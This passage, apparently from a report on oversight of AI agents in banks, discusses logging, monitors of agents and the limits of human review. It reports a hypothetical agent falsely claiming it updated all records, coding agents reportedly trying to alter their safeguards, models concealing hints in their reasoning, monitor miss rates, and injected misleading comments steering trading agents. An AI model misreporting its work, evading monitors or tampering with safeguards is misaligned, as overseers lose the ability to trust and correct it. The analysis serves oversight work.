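| 10:02:20 | Agent requests 40 address changes; software makes one and refuses 39 |
| 10:02:25 | Agent reports that it has updated all the records |

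The agent's final report is wrong, and the bank can tell only because its software recorded the 39 refusals. Ramasamy, an independent respondent to the FSB's consultation, recommended that institutions be able to reconstruct a system's behaviour from evidence other than the system's own reports. The software around the agent should therefore write the log and store it where the agent cannot edit it. This restriction is a reasonable precaution, since IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the code behind their safeguards and in some cases try to alter those safeguards.

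The refusals could set off an alert within seconds. ZioSec told the FSB that most of the serious failures in its testing first appeared in intermediate steps, such as unexpected tool use or searches beyond the task. ZioSec sells this kind of testing, but the claim is plausible, since an agent must request a harmful action before the software can carry it out. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automated alerts for unusual sequences of tool use and for steps that fail repeatedly.

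The next day, investigators could use the same log to see that the trouble began with the name search, which was unnecessary because Anna had already logged in. The version numbers would help them check whether the fault first appeared with a new model. JPMorgan Chase also wants records of who authorised each important action and how that authority passed from one agent to another.

If the bank did not limit the agent's access, it could use the log to identify the 39 customers whose addresses it had to restore, and write to them without waiting for complaints. If Anna's own card went to the wrong house, staff could check the log to see whether she or the agent had written the wrong number.

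A detailed log is also a new store of sensitive data. The bank could reduce the risk by recording which fields the agent read instead of copying their contents, and by restricting who can open the log. It should keep the log at least until the deadline for customer complaints has passed, or it may delete evidence that customers need.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

The agent's explanation at 10:02:19 is the least reliable entry in Anna's log. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out some of what influenced the answer. A model calculates each word from a vast number of internal values, and training that rewards correct answers does not necessarily reward accurate explanations.

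Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question and adding a misleading hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

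Some models write out their reasoning at length, then give the user a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases, across 12 models, where a misleading hint had swayed the model. The texts diverged in 55.4% of these cases, and the rate ranged from just under 20% for one model to almost 95% for another. A bank that keeps only the final answer could therefore lose useful information, and the amount will depend heavily on the model.

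Some evidence is encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models give substantially more faithful explanations than other models, and that their internal working may be more faithful than their visible answers.

These tests used planted hints, mostly in exam questions, so the percentages could be quite different for an agent that corrects addresses. The written reasoning is still worth keeping, because an investigator can use a note that 40 records are duplicates to decide where to look first. But the bank should rely on the record of tool use when the two conflict.

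### AI that monitors other AI

If the customer-service agent handles 10,000 requests a day and takes ten actions on each, it adds 100,000 actions to its log. Reading each day's log at three minutes per action would take 5,000 hours. The FSB accepts in the draft that people may need another AI to help monitor an agent's steps. The Asian Banker reported that some members of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, were themselves experimenting with AI that assesses other AI.

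Two AI companies' monitors for coding agents show how this can work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks riskier actions before they take effect. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check. For the others, the monitor receives the user's messages and the exact action the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read.

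Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one cannot influence the monitor's decision. Without them, the monitor sometimes cannot distinguish details the agent looked up from those it invented. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls in a person.

OpenAI's monitor checks the reasoning and tool use of the company's internal coding agents after they finish. According to IT Brief UK, it reviews each session within 30 minutes, grades the severity of any problem and alerts staff. AINews reported that in about five months it had reviewed tens of millions of sessions and sent people roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. That is fewer than one alert for every 10,000 sessions, which staff can manage, but we can't tell from the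 number of alerts how many problems the monitor missed.

A bank could use both approaches. After half an hour, it can still correct Anna's address before the post goes out, but it can no longer stop an instant payment.

Someone also has to act on the alerts. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) observes that monitoring typically goes no further than detecting a problem, and proposes sorting failures automatically by severity. At the invented bank, the customer-service team could deal with a single wrong house number in the morning, but an attempt to change 39 strangers' records should go immediately to an employee with the authority to suspend the agent.

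### How many alarms are false

Anthropic tested its monitor on 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents, and separately on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the harmful ones. Suppose 10 of the customer-service agent's 100,000 daily actions are harmful. A bank's monitor with the same error rates would block about 400 harmless actions a day and miss about two harmful ones.

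The monitor would catch about 8 of the 10 harmful actions. It would also flag 0.4% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 400, so only about 8 of the 408 alerts, or 2%, would be real. The share is this low because there are about 10,000 times as many harmless actions as harmful ones. If 100 of the day's actions were harmful instead of 10, about 17% of the alerts would be real.

Checking 408 alerts at three minutes each would take about 20 hours, or the work of three employees. Reading everything would take 5,000 hours, so the monitor is useful. But its reviewers would see almost 50 false alarms for every real one, which would make it hard to keep paying attention.

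Reducing false alarms usually means missing more harmful actions. Anthropic's monitor applies a quick filter, then checks the flagged actions more closely. In the bank's case, the filter alone would catch about 9 of the 10 harmful actions but raise 8,500 false alarms a day. The second check would remove about 8,100 of those false alarms but miss one more harmful action.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used a simple program to detect when a coding agent was stuck in a loop. When set to produce no false alarms, the program caught only 11.3% of failures. It needs almost no computing power, though, so a bank could use it to stop the most obvious cases automatically and leave the others to a better monitor.

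The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In a later, larger test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, many more than paid human testers did. However, in a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the monitor missed most of the actions that users had not authorised.

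The results probably differ so much because ambiguous requests are harder to judge. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Bank customers often write ambiguously. If Anna had asked the bank to "change my address everywhere", a monitor could have taken that as consent to all 40 changes. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in good results, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

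### Errors the monitor shares with the agent

A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model. Suppose 5 of the 10 daily harmful actions come from misreadings that the monitor shares. It would miss all 5 and catch about 4 of the others, down from about 8 in total. Staff would see slightly fewer alerts and might think the agent had improved.

The FSB suggests in the draft that comparing one AI model's output with another's is most helpful when the second model uses different data or methods. The same reasoning applies to monitors, so a model from another developer may help, although models trained on similar text can still make the same errors. For Anna's request, a short program that blocks any attempt to change more than one customer's address would have worked regardless of what either model concluded about the duplicates.

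### Sampled checks and continuous monitoring

JPMorgan Chase thinks periodic spot-checks may be enough for lower-risk AI, while higher-risk systems may need more continuous oversight. This is sensible because random samples find widespread faults quickly but can easily miss rare ones, as with the duplicated tasks. If staff check a random 5% of requests and a fault affects 60 requests, the sample has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them.

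Continuous monitoring covers every request but detects only the problems it was set up to find. An employee who reads a random sample may notice something nobody thought to monitor, such as replies to bereaved customers that are accurate but unkind. The FSB suggests that people periodically spot-check generative AI for consistency, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends that subject experts regularly read samples alongside the automated alerts.

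Reviewers should also compare similar cases. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* warns that averages can create false confidence and treats variation within a category as a signal in itself. For example, an agent might answer identical complaints about a fee by refunding $80 to half the customers and nothing to the others. The average refund would be $40, the same as if every customer had received $40.

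Random sampling is a poor way to measure how many harmful actions a monitor misses. In the false-alarm example, the monitor misses about two a day among the almost 100,000 actions it does not flag, so staff would have to read nearly 60,000 unflagged actions to find one. The bank would learn more by running 100 known harmful actions through a test copy of the monitor and counting how many it catches. The bank should repeat the test whenever the agent or the monitor changes.

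## Whether people can supervise agents effectively

Approval triggers, alerts and sampled checks all rely on an employee to notice that something is wrong. The main objection to the FSB's advice is that the employee may not notice, or may be too busy to look. The FSB partly concedes this in the June draft. It warns that people cannot practically monitor agents' decisions in real time as banks use more agents, and it lists the assumption that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" as a misconception.

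Some officials had already expressed doubts in May 2026, when *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to have a human in the loop. That makes sense for an AI system that writes thousands of summaries a day, but it is less satisfactory for payments, because holding an executive accountable does not recover the money.

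Firms had similar worries. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run an AI consortium with members from banks, technology companies and other organisations. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members said that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in market-facing work. In June, according to the Bank of England, members observed that firms rely widely on human approval, though it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, which uses simulations to explore how a system could fail. This can expose weaknesses before a system is launched, but it won't stop an individual bad payment once the system is in use.

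These were members' views, not Bank policy. A trade press article in February had a stronger headline, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). "Strained" seems more accurate for now, since some large American banks still keep people in the loop at every step. Whether they can continue depends largely on how many actions their agents take.

### How many reviewers a bank would need

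Suppose the invented bank now has 200 agents that each take 500 actions a day, or 100,000 actions in total. A reviewer who needs four minutes to check an action and works seven hours a day can check 105 actions, so the bank needs one reviewer for every 105 actions it checks each day.

| Actions that people check | Actions a day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100,000 | 6,667 | About 950 |
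| The 2% that meet a trigger | 2,000 | 133 | About 19 |
| 4%, if the trigger rate doubles | 4,000 | 267 | About 38 |
| 4%, with 400 agents | 8,000 | 533 | About 76 |

Few banks would hire 950 people to watch 200 agents, so the objection to checking everything holds. Triggers make the job manageable, but 19 reviewers is a minimum because it assumes that each reviews cases for seven hours without a meeting or a break. If each manages five and a half hours of review, the bank needs about 24.

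The trigger rate could double overnight because of a new scam, a lower payment threshold or a model update that makes the agents less confident. If the bank still has 19 reviewers, about 2,000 actions a day will go unchecked, and after five days the backlog will be 10,000. The reviewers could instead clear the queue by spending two minutes on each action rather than four. Their managers would see no backlog and might think the team was coping well. In this way, even hard-working reviewers can start rubber-stamping, or approving actions without properly checking them.

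### An overloaded court

The Superior Court of Los Angeles is an example of reviewers having too little time. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the company can request a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. The court's staff receive up to 30,000 of these requests each year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

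The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, such as a claim filed too late. More worryingly, in a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had major defects.

The attorneys did this work without the AI assistant the researchers were developing, so automation bias does not explain the result. Their situation was otherwise much like a bank reviewer's. Most requests were valid, time was short, and the people who stood to lose rarely objected (defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt cases).

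The researchers' assistants took about 14 minutes to check a case. If the bank's reviewers took as long, the bank would need 67 of them instead of 19 to check the 2,000 actions that met a trigger. A bank should therefore time some careful reviews before deciding how many people to hire. Otherwise it may hire as many as it can afford and set the time for each case to fit.

### A study in which AI helped reviewers

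Worledge and colleagues then tested whether AI could improve this kind of review. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases, which averaged about 55 pages. The assistant used a large language model to judge whether a case met each requirement, and showed the passages that supported its answer.

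Students with the AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. In 18 of the reviews, the company had asked for more than it was entitled to. Students with the assistant rejected 94% of these requests, compared with 61% for students without it. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students judged correctly.

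The study is good evidence that AI can help a reviewer but weaker evidence that a reviewer helps the AI, which matters more for the objection. Averaged across the seven requirements, unaided students were correct about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. Adding a student raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the assistant alone, and the researchers did not show that this gain was statistically significant. On one requirement, students with the assistant were slightly less accurate than the assistant alone.

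An improvement of one percentage point could still be worth having. If a bank's agents proposed 2,000 high-risk actions a day, it would mean 20 fewer wrong decisions a day. But the bank would be disappointed if it expected reviewers to catch nearly all of the agents' mistakes.

The assistant's design probably mattered a lot. Earlier research that Worledge and colleagues cite found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they can check can reduce this over-reliance. The assistant therefore took its quotations directly from the case files and highlighted them on the original pages. Similarly, showing a reviewer the payment, the customer's message and the relevant rule for a card refund would be more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the refund is fair, which might be harmful.

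The conditions were also unusually good. The students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff get, and the file contained factual answers to most of the questions. A reviewer deciding whether an agent should block a hotel may have no document that gives the answer.

### An experiment with bank staff

People do not always trust AI too much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. About half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, while the rest worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

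The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier. In the lending version, each received 100 units of experimental currency, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. The bankers then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Their pay depended on how much one of the borrowers they chose had returned.

Some participants decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the advised participants which system they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

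Participants followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias.

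Participants ignored much of the useful advice but still absorbed some of the prejudice. Those without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI tended to favour men. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is fair, and it is serious for banks that rely on a loan officer to catch an unfair model. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether staff would notice a plainly wrong payment, because participants were choosing between strangers for a few euros and many of the choices had no obvious mistake to find.

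### Automation bias and loss of skill

In other settings, people have trusted machines too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an October 2026 overview, describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The overview also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

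A bank's reviewers could have a harder job than the dermatologists, who saw the same image as the AI. An agent's request may come at the end of dozens of steps, and the reviewer sees only the last one unless the bank provides the earlier ones.

Trusting an agent that is nearly always right is also quite sensible. Suppose an agent is wrong in one of every 200 actions it sends for approval. A reviewer who checks 105 a day will see a mistake about every two days, and will have approved roughly 200 correct actions in between. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined in two studies how people judge an AI they know is usually, but not always, right, and concluded that giving them meaningful help is difficult.

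People's reliance on AI can change over time, too. The overview also cites research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. A bank that tests its reviewers only in the month it launches an agent could overestimate or underestimate how much they will rely on it later.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. After two years of approving an agent's drafts, a credit officer who once wrote proposals from scratch may be slower to notice a missing debt. New recruits may never learn to write a proposal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites earlier warnings that decision-support systems can diminish operators' judgement even when they keep the formal authority to decide. The experiments with law students and bankers can't show how quickly this happens,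 because each participant made only a dozen or so decisions.

A bank can guard against this loss of skill fairly cheaply by having people do some of the work themselves. At the invented bank, an employee can settle 20 card disputes a day by hand, so giving staff 2% of the 1,000 daily disputes would occupy one person. If employees took turns, they would all stay in practice, and the bank would have human decisions to compare with the agent's.

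### Rewarding good review

The FSB suggests several remedies for weak oversight. One is to give reviewers an incentive to work carefully by using performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions, though choosing those measures is difficult.

Suppose 1% of the actions that reach reviewers are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time, while a careful reviewer who catches 80% of the bad actions but wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones is right 97.8% of the time. If a bank gave a bonus for accuracy, it would go to the first reviewer, who catches none of the bad actions.

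The bank could instead add up the cost of each reviewer's mistakes. If a missed bad action costs $5,000 and a wrong rejection costs $20 in delay, the careless reviewer's mistakes cost the bank $50,000 for every 1,000 actions, compared with about $10,400 for the careful reviewer's.

Even a well-designed reward may not be enough. The bankers in the lending experiment earned more when they chose better borrowers, yet they still ignored advice that would have paid them more. They weren't told during the task which choices had been right, and participants in follow-up interviews said this was a problem. A bank should tell reviewers what happened to the payments they approved, including those that turned out badly weeks later.

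### Tracking overrides and checking reviewers

The FSB also suggests recording when people override AI and looking for suspicious patterns, such as a reviewer who approves every recommendation. This would have raised questions about the Los Angeles court, which rejected none of the 92 requests in the sample. But an approval rate is only a reason to investigate, because two reviewers with the same rate can catch very different numbers of errors. If 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong and each reviewer rejects 10, one might catch all 10 errors, while another who picks at random would catch an average of 0.1.

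Overrides can be a poor guide for improving the AI as well. The FSB suggests using them to refine the system, which assumes reviewers are usually right. If loan officers override a fair model because they prefer applicants of their own nationality, retraining the model on their decisions would teach it the same preference. Someone should check a sample of overrides before the bank uses them to refine the system.

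The draft asks institutions to assess whether the people overseeing AI are doing so effectively, but leaves the method open. These are some options:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions approved | A reviewer who never rejects anything | A very good agent deserves a high approval rate |
| Time spent on each action | Approvals too quick to involve any reading | Clear evidence can make a careful review faster |
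| Planted mistakes caught | Whether the reviewer notices errors | Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests |
| Good actions wrongly rejected | Excessive suspicion of the agent | The bank must recheck rejections to count them |
| Decisions with and without the agent's advice | How far the advice sways people | Each test case takes twice the work |

Planting mistakes is probably the most useful method, because the bank knows the right answer. It could add one false request to each reviewer's queue every working day, and program the payment system to block it if the reviewer approves it. After ten weeks, each reviewer would have seen 50. Someone who caught 40 would have caught 80%, although their true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who is barely checking requests, but not to rank a team for bonuses.

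The time measure is especially easy to misread. In the court study, students with the AI assistant were faster and more accurate, so a manager who treated speed as a sign of carelessness would have criticised the better group. An approval after two seconds is still suspicious, because nobody can read a file that quickly.

### Separating reviewers from developers, and training them

The FSB suggests that people who did not design or develop an AI system should monitor it after launch. This removes a conflict of interest, but these monitors can still be affected by automation bias or prejudice. For example, the bankers in the experiment were influenced by an AI they had not built.

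It also doesn't make reviewers independent of their employer. In the interviews, participants saw their role as representing their company's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer who fears being unpopular for stopping a profitable activity needs some protection from managers. Reviewers also need to be able to ask an agent's developers questions, because they often know its weaknesses best.

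Training is the remedy with the least direct support from these experiments. All the law students had the same training, so the study can't show how much it helped, and some over-reliance remained afterwards. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI and explicitly mentions automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). But telling people about a bias may not protect them from it. In the lending experiment, researchers warned participants that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and its advice still shifted their choices.

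More specific training may work better. Participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI, which a general course on its risks would not give them. A bank could have new reviewers work through 50 old cases, including several in which the agent was wrong, and tell them after each one what they should have noticed. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* also mentions designs called cognitive forcing functions, which prompt people to think before accepting a recommendation. For example, a bank could have reviewers enter the amount they would refund before the software shows them the agent's figure. This takes longer, so it suits large decisions better than small ones.

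Less prominently than these, the FSB suggests designing the system so that staff can assess its outputs. This suggestion has the best experimental support of any the FSB makes. The court study supports it directly, since the assistant gave students evidence they could quickly check.

### When human approval works

The evidence against human approval is strongest for frequent, fast, low-stakes decisions, and approval makes much more sense for the rare, slow, high-stakes decisions that banks also make.

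Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour. Spending four minutes checking a $180 refund costs $4, so the review pays for itself only if it prevents at least one wrong refund in every 45 checked. A bad business loan might lose the bank $400,000. Spending three hours reviewing each loan would cost $180 and pay for itself if it prevented one such loss in about 2,200 loans, which even a mediocre reviewer could do.

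Slow decisions also give people time to find out things the agent doesn't know. Participants in the lending experiment saw only the characteristics on the screen, which the AI also had, so they could add little except their own preferences. A loan officer can visit the business, phone a supplier or ask why sales fell in March. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. That may be an overstatement, given how poorly the experiment's participants used their discretion, but the argument is much stronger when the officer has information the AI lacks.

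Human approval also limits how fast things can go wrong. A careless reviewer who spends ten seconds on each payment can approve about 2,500 in a seven-hour day. Without approval, an agent running in many copies might send that many within minutes.

| Decision | Does it suit human approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A large business loan | Yes | It already takes days, and a mistake is very expensive |
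| A large first payment to a new supplier | Yes | A phone call can confirm the account number |
| Closing a customer's account | Usually | It is rarely urgent and can do serious harm |
| A new fraud-detection rule | Usually | One approval covers many payments, but fraud continues during the wait |
| A $180 card refund | Only if something looks unusual | Routine checks cost too much for what they save |
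| A card payment in a shop | No | The customer is waiting at the till |
| A high-speed share trade | No | The price will change before anyone can read the request |

The October advice on risk-based triggers fits this division well, as long as banks choose triggers that send people a few important decisions. A bank that sends them thousands of trivial ones will have the same problem as the Los Angeles court.

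One drawback of rare decisions is that reviewers get little practice. An employee who sees two account closures a month may forget what a mistaken one looks like. The bank could add a few old cases with known outcomes each month to keep the employee in practice and measure what share of mistakes they catch.

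## What oversight inside each bank can do for the whole financial system

A reviewer who stops a bad payment protects one bank and its customers, but the FSB argued in the June draft that responsible AI adoption by individual institutions also reduces risks to financial stability. This matters to the FSB because the G20 created it to prevent crises that spread between institutions. The link is clearest for a very large bank, whose failure could bring down the banks that lent to it. Focusing on banks is also practical because the FSB's members already supervise them, while most have much less authority over the companies that build AI models.

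### How the FSB's concern about AI developed

The FSB first assessed AI in finance in 2017, when it was already concerned that firms could come to depend on technology companies outside regulators' reach. In its November 2024 update, it named four vulnerabilities that AI could worsen:

- Many institutions rely on the same few providers of models and computing.
- Institutions that use similar models and data may trade or lend in similar ways, which the FSB calls market correlation.
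- AI can help attackers and give them new targets.
- Models can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect, especially where data or governance is poor.

A bank can do a lot about faulty models, and a fair amount about cyber attacks, by limiting and monitoring its own agents. Market correlation and reliance on the same providers are harder for a bank to address, because they are patterns across many banks and can arise without any bank making a mistake.

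Authorities need data from many institutions to see such patterns. In October 2025 the FSB published a report on how authorities could monitor AI adoption and related vulnerabilities, and found that this monitoring was still at an early stage.

Bailey's August 2026 letter to the G20 concentrated on frontier AI and cyber risk. He wrote that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across the system, especially because firms rely on so few service providers (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The ABA Banking Journal (2026) quoted his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", or computers with nothing installed on them.

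According to an FSB press release (2026), Bailey also used the letter to ask governments to support the safe release and deployment of models as a priority. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported his warning that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

The letter is weaker evidence that the FSB considers banks' own agents a threat to the system. The blogger elmerdata pointed out in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* that Bailey did not call autonomous agents a systemic risk. Some of the draft's practices could help a bank survive an attack even though the FSB did not design them for frontier AI risks, but no bank can decide whether an AI company releases a model that attackers will use.

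### A false report and thirty lenders

Suppose 30 banks each lend $100 million overnight to another bank, Northern. The loans come due every morning, and an AI agent at each lender decides whether to lend again. One morning a false report spreads that Northern has lost heavily on property loans. Because the agents use similar models and read the same news, all 30 decide not to lend.

Northern has now lost $3 billion of funding and has only $1 billion in cash, so it has to raise the other $2 billion by selling bonds. If a quick sale fetches 5% less than the bonds are worth, it must sell about $2.1 billion of them and will lose about $105 million. That loss would make the morning's false report of losses partly true by the afternoon. The sale also pushes down the price of bonds that other banks hold, and their agents may treat the lower price as further bad news.

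Every agent has stayed within its limits. Approval triggers usually apply to actions that spend money or take on risk, so an agent might need two people's approval to lend $100 million but no approval to decline, which is the safe choice from the lender's point of view.

| Stage | What a reviewer at one lender could do | What the reviewer could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The false report spreads | Phone Northern or look for a second source | Whether other banks' agents are relying on the same report |
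| The agent declines to lend | Delay or reverse the decision, if a trigger covers large cuts in lending | That 29 other lenders are doing the same |
| Northern sells bonds | Stop the agent from treating the lower price as independent evidence | Who is selling, and why |
| Northern announces a real loss | Very little | Whether a central bank is about to lend to Northern |

The reviewer might also agree with the agent, because lenders have little to gain by staying when they suspect that others will leave. People have started many runs without AI. In March 2023, for example, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. A human approval step would help mainly by slowing the lenders down, which might give Northern time to show that the report was false.

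### Whether agents at different banks would act alike

The example assumes that 30 agents would make the same decision. So far, researchers can test this only in simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market.

In the most direct test, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. Because a good trader should act to close the price gap, the researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to it and compared the rest.

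This remaining behaviour was more alike when both models in a pair were more capable. Capability, together with whether the models came from the same company, explained 48% to 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than others, but this result is tentative because only a handful of the 21 pairs shared a company. If it holds, buying models from different companies would not be enough to stop banks from acting alike.

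Similarity matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If one agent lends too readily and another too cautiously, their average may be about right. For *N* agents whose remaining behaviour has variance *σ²* and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is:

(1 − *ρ*)*σ²*/*N* + *ρσ²*

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated *σ²* at 0.021 and *ρσ²* at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. With 100 independent agents, the variance of the average would fall to about 0.0002. With a correlation of about 0.5, it would be about 0.010, nearly fifty times as much.

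AI traders that act alike can also make prices more accurate. The researchers simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds, during which its true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The AI traders had accurate information and all pushed the price toward the true value.

The result reversed when the researchers gave every AI trader eight misleading comments in each round, all saying that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Only 42% of one model's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

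This was close to a worst case. The comments all contained the same instruction, to trade on the lower estimate, and the agents had no way to check them. A bank's agent might have several sources of news and a reviewer who could phone someone to check a claim. The researchers also ran each condition only three times, with models well behind the best available by September 2026. Still, an attacker might be able to create such a situation on purpose. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead another trader and raised its own profit by about 50%.

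Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a situation much like Northern's. Eight AI lenders had lent to a borrower whose assets would pay out later than its debts came due. The borrower could repay everyone if the lenders waited, but repaying early could force it to sell assets at a discount. The researchers ran the simulation five times with each of seven models. The borrower defaulted in 29 of the 35 runs, and 26 of those defaults came before its first assets had paid out.

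In a second simulation, with 15 AI depositors at one bank, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. The results also varied, so it would be hard to pick a safe model. With DeepSeek's model, the bank survived all five runs, but the borrower defaulted in all five.

The high failure rates partly reflect the design. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could realistically fail, and every agent in a run used the same model. When they made conditions easier for four of the models, the bank still survived only 3 of 20 runs, so the result does not depend on one choice of settings. But the study had no human participants for comparison, and the simulated bank had only its own cash and assets, whereas real banks have deposit insurance and can borrow from a central bank. The researchers write that their results are not forecasts of real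 crises.

By contrast, an experiment with a human comparison found that language models copied others less often than people did. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on finance professionals. Each participant received a private clue about an asset and could see what earlier participants had done. The models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and copy the crowd, made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'.

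These findings are compatible. Hansen and Lee gave agents different clues and measured whether they copied each other. Northern's lenders would not need to copy anyone to act alike, because they would all have read the same report and interpreted it in a similar way. Having agents trust their own reading of the news offers no protection if they all read it the same way.

Even modest contagion could matter, since runs may have a tipping point. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated depositors at several banks who could read each other's posts. In the simulation, the risk of failures spreading between banks rose sharply once the rate of information spillover between them reached about 0.10. The study used a language model to stand in for human depositors, so it offers evidence about how runs spread but doesn't show how banks' agents would behave.

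Together, the simulations give good reason to test groups of agents as well as single ones. A supervisor cannot use them to estimate how likely a run like Northern's is, or to judge whether AI lenders would be worse than human ones.

### When one provider fails or changes its model

Failures in shared technology have already disrupted many financial firms at once. In *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech that the FSB published in October 2026, the chair of the European Union's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, described a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October. It disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, and services at several other institutions. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a global outage with losses of about $5.4 billion,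 according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, though many of the companies affected were outside finance.

Neither failure began with an AI model, but a model that many banks use could fail in the same way. Suppose 12 of the 30 banks run their agents on one company's model, and it stops working at 9 am. Reviewers would notice quickly and could handle the most urgent cases themselves. Each bank also plans to switch to a second provider, but all 12 have picked the same one, which has enough spare capacity for only three of them.

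None of the 12 banks would have found this problem by testing its own plan, because the switch would have worked for a single bank on a quiet Sunday. A bank may not know how much it relies on one model, because it could buy fraud software and a customer-service agent from two companies that use the same underlying model.

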